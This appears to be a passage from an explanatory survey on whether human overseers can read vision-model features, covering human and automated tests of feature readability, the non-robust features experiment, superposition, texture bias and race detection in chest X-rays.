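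The cat-and-car neuron has the same weakness under either reading. An overseer enforcing the rule "do not use cats" would probably flag a neuron labelled "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts". The label "V shapes" is shorter and may well be more accurate, but the same overseer would overlook a neuron with that label, even though cat faces make it fire.

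## Measuring whether people can read a vision model's features

The labels "curve" and "V shape" came from researchers who had spent months or years on one network. Most overseers lack that experience and would have to read features that somebody else has found. Some researchers measure how well ordinary people can do this using psychophysics, the branch of psychology that tests perception by showing many people controlled pictures and scoring their answers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision models this way and found that people understood the features of newer, more general models less well than those of an older kind of model of the same size. It also replaced the test used in earlier studies, because people could pass the old one without understanding the feature.

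### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier test, which used InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine pictures that strongly excite a neuron, and on the other, nine that excite it least. They picked which of two new photographs in the middle also excites the neuron. They were right 92% of the time when the nine strong pictures were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualisations. Without any reference pictures, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only ten people took part, but participants in a second experiment with 23 people also did better with photographs, and people familiar with such networks did no better than the others.

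Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the neuron's activation. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested a harder version in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy still activated the neuron more strongly. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference pictures and about 67% with them, whether the references were photographs or feature visualisations. This is a small gain for a task that resembles what researchers did when they cut the caption out of the horse photograph.

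*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) then used the original two-photograph test to compare nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million weights, trained on about one million to 400 million pictures. More than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons showed no gain from larger networks or larger training sets. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on all nine networks, and none was easier to read than InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest. One reason to expect larger networks to be more readable is that they have more neurons, so each feature could have its own.

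Even the 80% accuracy depended on using pictures that produced extreme activations. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and accuracy fell sharply. With feature visualisations as references, it fell almost to chance. Seeing the nine pictures that activate a neuron most may therefore tell a person little about how it responds to others.

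### Right answers without understanding

Three of Borowski's participants said the pictures that excite the neuron least were important to their choices. If several of those pictures and one of the two new photographs show corn, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the neuron detects.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine strong pictures with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 for the neuron. These reveal almost nothing about the neuron, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. But participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, an older image network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and combines information across them.

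In the 2023 comparison, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Their gains over the new baselines are 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. The reversal is less well established than the flaw in the original comparison, because each baseline is uncertain by about two points and subtraction is only one way to correct for the baselines. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives 23 out of 40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 out of 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Both are 57%, so the two networks tie. With either correction, the original three-point lead is not evidence that ResNet-50 is more readable.

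The choice of what counts as a feature can also change which network ranks as more readable. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had already noticed that people could solve the test by exclusion, and added a control for it. They asked 481 people about two older networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, using either single neurons or directions from a learned dictionary, computed with a simpler relative of the sparse autoencoder. People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the dictionary directions, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more readable than VGG16 only when the researchers used the dictionary. This is evidence against reading those two networks neuron by neuron, as Cammarata proposes for networks in general.

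### A program in place of the participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every neuron in InceptionV1 with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. The program uses a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures are. For each of the two new photographs, it takes the average similarity to the strong pictures and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. The larger the gap between the two results, the higher the probability it assigns to the right choice.

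The invented numbers below show that the program can pass the test in two ways.

| Situation | Photograph | Similarity to strong pictures | Similarity to weak pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pictures share a clear pattern | right | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Only the weak pictures share a pattern | right | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

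The gap is 0.35 in both situations, so the program gives the neuron the same score, even though the strong pictures reveal nothing in the second. The measure can therefore reproduce the shortcut that people take.

The program's scores for single neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also had the program choose the neurons it rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed both predictions.

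The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. InceptionV1 ranked first, and models more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower (correlation roughly −0.5). In a first exploratory test, sparse autoencoders brought no systematic improvement, unlike the dictionaries in the human experiment. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because its neurons respond strongly to colour, which is easy to match by eye. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes form early and that more complex ones later replace them.

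Measures that take less effort than asking people are worse guides to whether features are readable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examined standard measures of autoencoder quality, such as how few features are active at once and how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. These measures did not correlate with one another or with a readability score that the researchers had checked in a user study.

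### Clicking on a feature and describing it

The 2026 comparison covers six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on large general collections and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with text. All except the smaller ViT-S are about the same size.

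Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model, and a linear classifier on top of each model to sort ImageNet photographs. For each of 559 photographs from different broad categories, they selected the three features that contributed most to its classification, which gave 545 to 1,305 distinct features per model. Selecting features with the same photographs for every model makes the comparison fairer than drawing them at random would.

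For each feature, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where it fires in each photograph. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis uses roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

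To score a click, the researchers compare it with a heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels no brighter than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the map's average brightness. The score is then

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot of average brightness scores 0.5, the darkest spot scores about 0 and the brightest scores 1. If a feature fires in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. On a more even map, where half the pixels are below average, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

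Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicking has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for the even map and only 0.35 for the concentrated one. This puts models whose features fire in small areas at a disadvantage. People also tend not to click at random. Someone who ignores the explanation and clicks on the main object may well score above 0.5, since a feature that matters for classifying a photograph often lies on the object. The new task removes the shortcut of ruling out one photograph, but probably not the shortcut of clicking on the main object.

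The descriptions get two scores. Plausibility measures how similar a description is to the image areas where the feature fires most strongly, as computed by a separate model that compares text with pictures. The chance level for plausibility is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Model | Training | Clicking (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
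|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident with DINOv2, yet it came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, but they show the danger of asking people whether an explanation is clear, because an overseer who chose a model that way would have picked DINOv2.

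The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the method used to make the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from a different method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind, and both beat ViT-S (69.2). DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind. The evidence that those two are harder to read is therefore stronger than the evidence that foundation models as a group are.

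### Which models people could read

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling the regions of a scene, and telling which parts of a picture belong to the same object. They conclude that readability and capability are largely independent. But with six models, a correlation has to be about ±0.8 or stronger to be significant. Seven of the nine correlations were negative, and the one between scene labelling and plausibility was −0.77. The results are consistent with a moderate trade-off like the one seen with the automated measure across 835 models.

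Readability did go with local activations. For each feature, the researchers computed a number that is 0 when a heat map is equally bright everywhere and 1 when all the brightness is in one pixel:

H = (√n − sum/length) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, "sum" adds up their values, and "length" is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map of four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1. The models' averages correlated at 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that fires on one spot gives people something definite to point to or name, but when a feature fires across half the picture, they have to guess what the regions share. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicking.

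The researchers derive this measure from the same heat maps they use to score the clicks, so the method may account for part of the relation. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activation was and how well people understood the neuron, but they compared single neurons, while the 2026 analysis compares whole models.

Models also tended to have more readable features when their internal similarities matched people's broad judgements, such as that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on a second. Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, was not detectably related to readability.

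These two properties may vary together, and six models are too few to separate them. The supervised models may also have had an advantage because they learned from named classes and the test used their last layer, where features are likely to resemble things people have names for.

### Naming a feature and predicting a classification

Participants in these experiments did not predict which class the model would choose. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines explanation utility as the share of a model's outputs that people predict correctly with an explanation minus the share they predict correctly without one. In the final round of Colin's 2022 heat map experiment, Grad-CAM's utility was about 21 percentage points for wolves and huskies, but no method had any utility for the two fox species.

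A person could name features correctly and still have no such advantage. The autoencoders in the six-model study keep 38 features active for each patch of a photograph, but the researchers selected only the three most important features per photograph. Suppose a photograph has a single patch, and its three selected features add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the classifier's preference for "red fox" over "kit fox". A participant who names all three correctly would reasonably predict "red fox". But if each of the other 35 features subtracts 0.04, the total is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the classifier's output is "kit fox".

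## Predictive patterns that people cannot see: the mislabelled-image experiment

The clicking and naming tests assume that a feature corresponds to something a person can see. Training doesn't ensure this, because it strengthens any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether image classifiers use patterns that people can't see, and whether those patterns are genuine regularities in photographs.

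A change to a photograph's pixels that is too slight for people to notice can make a network that recognised the original put the altered copy in a different class. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the change alters a pattern that helps to classify ordinary photographs. Many researchers had instead treated these errors as aberrations caused by quirks of the training sample or by the huge number of pixels.

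### Training on labels that look wrong

Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which consists of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, deer, dog and frog. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary pictures with their correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Change the picture slightly, so that the trained network puts it in the target class.
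4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values, and the limit was 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (three colours for each pixel), so a change of 0.5 spread evenly would alter each value by about 0.009, less than 1% of the range.

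Ilyas and colleagues made two such training sets. In the random-label set, the program drew each target class at random, so a label matched the visible picture only by chance. In the shifted-label set, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer" and every dog the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of the shifted-label set would label cats as deer and score close to 0% on the ordinary test.

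| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal, and 118 of the 203 are dogs, so always answering "dog" could score about 58%. But neither altered set would teach a network to do that, because the random labels were spread evenly across the nine kinds, and no dog image was labelled "dog" in the set with shifted labels.

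In the shifted-label set, only the faint changes linked pictures to labels in a way that would help on the test. The new network must therefore have learned from them, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. The two new networks scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (shifted labels) on a separate set of CIFAR-style pictures other researchers had collected, so the result does not depend on one test set.

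In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robustly trained network in step 3 to make the shifted-label set. Robust training continually alters the training pictures to mislead the network, so the network learns to rely on patterns that survive small changes. The new network trained on this set scored only 5.8% on the ordinary test, but 65.5% when they shifted the test labels in the same way, so that cats counted as deer. The new network from the original experiment gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. It therefore followed the invisible patterns more often than the visible ones when the two pointed to different classes.

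### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if, for some threshold ρ above zero,

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average still reaches some threshold γ above zero when every picture undergoes the worst change δ of the permitted size:

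E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Suppose the data consist of four equally common pictures, and a permitted change can move f by up to 1.

| Picture | y | f(x) | y·f(x) | y·f(x) after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear cat | +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| borderline cat | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| clear dog | −1 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| borderline dog | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| average | | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

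This feature is useful because its average is 0.8. The worst changes lower the average to −0.2, so the feature is not robust, and someone who can make such changes can use it to cause classification errors.

A permitted change can shift f further when ordinary pictures differ less in what f measures. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that if f is a weighted sum of pixels, its average after the worst permitted change is its usefulness minus the largest shift such a change can cause. If the squared weights add up to 1, this shift is the size of the change divided by the standard deviation of the sum across ordinary pictures. For example, a sum that adds and subtracts neighbouring pixels in a checkerboard pattern varies little, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and the terms nearly cancel. If its standard deviation is 0.5, a change of size 0.5 shifts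 f by 1, as in the table. If every weight is positive, the sum measures the brightness of the whole picture, which varies a great deal. If its standard deviation is 14, the same change shifts f by less than 0.04, and a usefulness of 0.8 drops only to 0.76.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and fragile, even though people can see its useful part. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such mixtures can't explain their result. Small changes would flip only the useless part, so the visible part of each picture would still be paired with the wrong label, and the new network would fail the ordinary test.

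### Pictures stripped of fragile patterns

The companion experiment removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures. For each picture, a program chose another at random, adjusted it until it and the original produced similar responses in the last internal layer of a robust network, and gave it the original's label. Patterns that the robust network does not use came from the randomly chosen picture, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, the team built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network.

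| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | After changes of size 0.25 | After changes of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training, ordinary pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| robust training, ordinary pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| ordinary training, stripped pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| ordinary training, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the stripped pictures classified nearly half of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 4.49% for one trained the same way on ordinary pictures. Weakness against altered pictures therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method. Robust training did much better, so the stripping procedure either left in some fragile patterns or missed another cause. The last two columns show how the networks performed against the worst changes a search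 could find, which is weaker evidence than a proof that no small change alters the label.

The control pictures also look mislabelled, because they tend to resemble the randomly chosen starting picture instead of the one that supplied the label. A network trained on them still scored 87.68% on ordinary photographs.

### Why some decision rules may have no human wording

Even a perfect tool for explaining networks would, for the patterns in this experiment, give an accurate description of something that nobody has ever noticed in a photograph. Better tools could eventually solve other problems, such as a network having too many weights or spreading its features over many neurons. The patterns also predict the labels of new pictures, so nobody can dismiss them as a fault in the network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while models rely on such features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations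 that are both human-meaningful and faithful". They add that making explanations look more natural, as the remedies in *Feature Visualization* do, may hide what the network uses.

But people can sometimes describe a pattern that they can't see. The checkerboard above is invisible at a strength of 1%, yet it has a short name, and a program could amplify it until anyone could see it. The experiment doesn't show whether the patterns that networks use are mostly this simple, or whether each combines thousands of pixels in a way that no phrase could describe.

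Some evidence suggests that these patterns are less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. In its main experiment, a classifier that could learn only from fragile features scored well above chance on test pictures in which only robust features were useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a study in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did well above chance for most of the images. But guessing the label is easier than naming the pattern that produced it, and the paper accepts that networks use predictive features that people can't recognise, perhaps because our eyesight is not sharp enough.

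### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 Distill published six comments on the paper, with responses from Ilyas and colleagues. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the mislabelled-image experiment.

Goh suspected that the altered pictures contained faint traces of visible cues. For example, changing a picture of a dog to push a classifier towards "aeroplane" might tint it slightly blue, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered pictures using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on the ordinary test after training on the random-label set, so visible cues explain at least part of that set's 63.3% result. After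 training on the shifted-label set it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The 43.7% result for shifted labels is therefore better evidence of predictive patterns that people cannot see.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the shifted-label experiment with larger changes and got 33.2% accuracy on the ordinary test. He then used changes that misled one particular network but not others trained for the same task. A new network trained on those pictures scored 2.8% and gave the shifted label 70.8% of the time. Some adversarial examples thus exploit faults of a single network and carry no information about the classes. Nakkiran also showed that such faults can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. He trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong, and it memorised the wrong labels. Tiny changes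 could flip its answer for almost any square, although a simple rule for the task tolerates changes 90 times as large.

Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. Because some do, they argue, fixing the faults of individual networks will not remove the weakness.

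Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when the pictures are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it had misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these pictures alone scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace attributes this to the labels, which come from a trained network and so pass on some of what it learned. He also trained a network using only pictures of clothes that another network had labelled as digits, and it read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

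Wallace's result makes the mislabelled-image experiment less surprising, but it fits the original claim. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network might label a horse on a green background "frog" because green backgrounds often go with frogs, and that a new network trained on this mistake would learn something true about frogs. The helpful cue in Wallace's set could therefore be as visible as a green background. In the mislabelled-image experiment, the shifted labels rule out that possibility.

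### Superposition as a possible source

A network that stores more features than it has neurons may be sensitive to small changes for a different reason. Suppose the direction that represents "frog" has an overlap of 0.05 with the directions of 200 other features. Raising each of those features by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the frog reading, as much as a real frog would. Ordinary photographs rarely activate so many overlapping features together, but someone can do so by deliberately altering the pixels.

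*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported this link in very small networks but left open how much it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons. The more features a network packed in, the more easily small changes disturbed it, except in one arrangement of the features. Robust training reduced the packing. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real image classifier, so for ResNet-18 they compared versions trained to withstand changes of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the ordinary network's last stage, altered pictures activated an average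 of 351 autoencoder features, compared with 126 for unaltered pictures.

The autoencoder result fits both accounts. If robust training makes a network discard fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the network has fewer features to store, which should also make its activations easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't the only cause. In a small network with as many neurons as classes, all 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed. They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow last layer. When the ten classes shared two neurons, the overlaps between classes predicted well which other classes' scores a change to the image would raise or lower (a correlation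 of 0.89). With ten neurons the correlation was only 0.16, so overlap in the last layer explains much less when that layer has as many neurons as classes.

Whether the patterns can have names depends partly on which of these accounts is right. If superposition is the main cause, the change that makes the network classify a cat as a deer slightly alters many features, each of which might have an ordinary name. If fragile patterns are features in their own right, some of the network's basic units may have no such name.

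### Texture against shape

A related claim is that networks rely on cues that people can see but rarely use. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program to combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, whereas people tend to classify such images by outline. The same kind of network learned to rely on shape when it was trained on images whose surfaces had been changed in a similar way.

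Researchers came to measure this with a score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score excludes all other answers. If a network gives the shape's class for 150 pictures out of 1,000, the texture's class for 450 and some other class for 400, its shape bias is 25%, although texture decided fewer than half of its answers. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70–80% of trials. But when the test pictures had the foreign texture only on the object and not in the background, the score rose about as much as after training on restyled pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the supposed textures often contain recognisable outlines of the object they came from.

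Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make similar objections and note that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. They replaced the conflicting pictures with a test that removes one cue at a time. They cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape, and smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that the people and the networks each kept.

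| Classifier | Shuffled, 3 × 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 × 6 tiles | Smoothed texture | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the treatments differ in strength. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left about 18% of the shape. Comparing classifiers is safer because all of them were tested on the same pictures. Modern training more than doubled the share that ResNet-50 kept after the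 finer shuffling, and CLIP, which has more than three times as many weights, came close to people on every test. So the texture preference of 2018 came at least partly from how researchers trained networks at the time. Even if the original claim had held up, a texture preference would trouble an overseer less than the mislabelled pictures do, because people can state and check a rule like "elephant skin".

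### What robust training does to readability, and its cost

Robust training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, and the remaining features are easier for people to recognise. Ilyas and colleagues also started their stripping procedure from random noise instead of a random photograph. When the program matched the activations of a robust network, the noise turned into a picture that resembled the original, but matching those of an ordinary network did not produce this resemblance. They also cite earlier work which found that gradient maps of robust networks look more meaningful. Gorton and Lewis cite a finding that neurons in robust networks correspond more closely to concepts that people understand.

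In the CIFAR-10 experiment, robust training nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary pictures, from 4.75% to 9.17%. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since a network with less superposition can store fewer features. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two input values in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss depends on the data.

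Robust training only stops a network from relying on patterns that the kind of change used in training can disrupt. The copyright caption on the horse photographs is large enough to read, so tiny changes to the pixels would not erase it, and a robust network could still learn to use it as evidence of a horse.

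## X-ray classifiers that recognise race, and the rule not to use it

Ordinary medical scans contain an invisible pattern linked to race, which nobody added on purpose, unlike the patterns in the mislabelled pictures. This makes a simple rule, "a diagnostic model must not use race", very hard to check.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. Three of their nine datasets contained more than 220,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The others contained chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

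AUC here measures how well a network ranks members of a racial group above other patients. A chest X-ray network had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients in the collection it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 in the other two collections. A CT network had an AUC of 0.96 on the collection it was trained on, and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. A mammogram network had an AUC of 0.81. Because the X-ray and CT networks also scored well on collections they were not trained on, a quirk of one hospital, like the caption on the horse photographs, is unlikely to explain the finding.

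Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested this with 480 chest X-rays and three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience. A simple classifier that read a network's activations recovered more about the patients' race, sex and age than the radiologists did. The comparison was uneven, because the radiologists had no practice at the task and the classifier had learned from labelled examples. But radiologists who can't see signs of race in an X-ray would also struggle to notice when a network relies on them.

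### Looking for the cue

Gichoya and colleagues first tested whether known differences between groups of patients could account for the result.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| body mass index | predict race from this number alone | 0.55 |
| disease | predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| breast density and age | predict race from these two alone | 0.61 |
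| age, sex, disease and body build | predict race from all of them together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| average brightness of tissues | predict race from the averages alone | 0.50 |
| bone density | clip the brightest parts of the X-ray, then use the image | about 0.95 |

A cue that scores 0.55 alone can't be the main reason for a network's 0.98. The networks also still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass, and 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays with no sign of disease. But body mass index doesn't capture where the fat lies, which an X-ray shows, and nobody checked whether some bone remained visible after the clipping. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases also scored only 0.75, which fits poorly with the other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may explain some of the drop, but disease could still supply part of the signal.

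The team also failed to trace the cue to one part of the image. They divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference, while a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Networks predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs, and best from the full image. When the team covered the regions that heat maps marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Heat maps had exposed the caption because it sat in one corner, but they are much less useful for a cue that is nearly everywhere in the image.

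The team then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks predicted race well from low-pass images until these were severely blurred. They also did well on high-pass images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, networks predicted race better than chance. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location predicted race about as well as the others.

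These experiments rule out a cue confined to one region or one level of detail, and make any single measured trait an unlikely explanation. The classifiers could still be combining many weak cues, which Gichoya and colleagues accept could be partly responsible, or detecting differences in how hospital staff take the images. The team noted that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients all went through the same process, "presumably independently of race", but did not establish this.

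### Later, partial explanations

That presumption now looks doubtful. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Lotter found that recording parameters, such as the patient's position, contribute heavily to the recognition of race. Staff usually take the X-ray from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back, often with a portable machine, if the patient is too ill to stand. If front-to-back X-rays are more common in one racial group, the view predicts race.

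The view can't be the whole explanation. If 70% of one group and 50% of another had the front-to-back view, the view alone would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Other settings could add to this by changing the brightness and contrast of the whole image, which would also explain why any ninth of the picture is enough. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether race is embedded in the shades of grey rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that a count of how many pixels have each shade, without their positions, was enough to identify race. This is compatible with the 0.50 for average brightness, because two images can have the same average and very different spreads.

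*RadDiff* (2026) tries to describe the cue in words. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected the images of White and Asian patients on which it was more than 95% confident, and had a program describe how the two sets differed. They conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. This is suggestive, but the classifier may not rely on the differences the program described, and its most confident cases may not be typical.

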